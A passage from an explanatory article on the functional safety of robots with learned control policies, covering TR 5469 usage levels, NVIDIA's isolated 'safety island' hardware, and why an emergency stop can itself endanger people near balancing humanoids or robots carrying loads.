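Even when the learned policy is separate from the safety function, it can affect safety through how often it triggers that function. Suppose the stop function fails once in every 100,000 times the robot needs it. A policy that triggers it ten times a day would encounter a failure about once in 27 years, but one that triggers it 1,000 times a day would encounter one every 100 days. TR 5469 assigns usage level C to AI that is outside the safety function but can still affect how often the function has to act. Its example table allows such AI to learn only during development. Continued learning in operation is an option only at level D, where the AI can't affect the safety function at all. Under that scheme, a navigation policy that keeps learning in the corridor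 would be hard to justify, even with a certified stop.

NVIDIA's Halos for Robotics is a commercial example, though the details come from the company. Its IGX Thor computer contains a "safety island" that is physically isolated from the main processors and has its own power, clocks and connections. In one software configuration, AI programs run in a Linux partition and safety-critical functions run in a separate partition on QNX, a real-time operating system. Agility, which makes the humanoid robot Digit, is building the platform into its system for detecting people.

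This isolation can keep a crash in the AI software from disabling the safety program, but it doesn't make a neural network better at recognising people. If the safety program relies on a learned person detector, the assurance case needs evidence for that detector too. NVIDIA also describes the safety island as "capable" of SIL 3, a demanding level in the functional safety standard IEC 61508, but that rating covers a component, not a finished robot.

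### When stopping is the hazard

A certified stop is a good safeguard for a wheeled robot with a closed box, but a robot that balances on two legs may fall over if the stop cuts its power. The draft of ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, defines the robots it covers by this property. If a 65 kg humanoid's centre of mass drops by 0.9 m, the fall releases about 570 joules. By comparison, the arm study by Thumm and colleagues limited blunt contact with a person's chest to 1.6 joules.

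A load can cause the same problem. The hard stop that keeps an arm away from a person may spill hot coffee on them, and an arm that loses power may drop what it holds. TR 5469 therefore advises designers to check that inertia or instability can't prevent the backup controller from reaching a safe state.

For a humanoid, that state might be kneeling, but the robot needs power and active balance to reach it. If a learned policy provides the balance, the policy becomes part of the safety function, and the manufacturer must justify it despite the separation. The alternative is a second, conventional controller that can bring the robot down from any posture the policy might leave it in, including standing on one foot while holding a box.

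Kneeling also takes time. Suppose the robot is 1.7 m tall and needs 3 s to kneel. A person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 4.8 m in that time, so the robot has to start kneeling when the person is 6.5 m away. In a busy corridor, it would be kneeling for most of the day.
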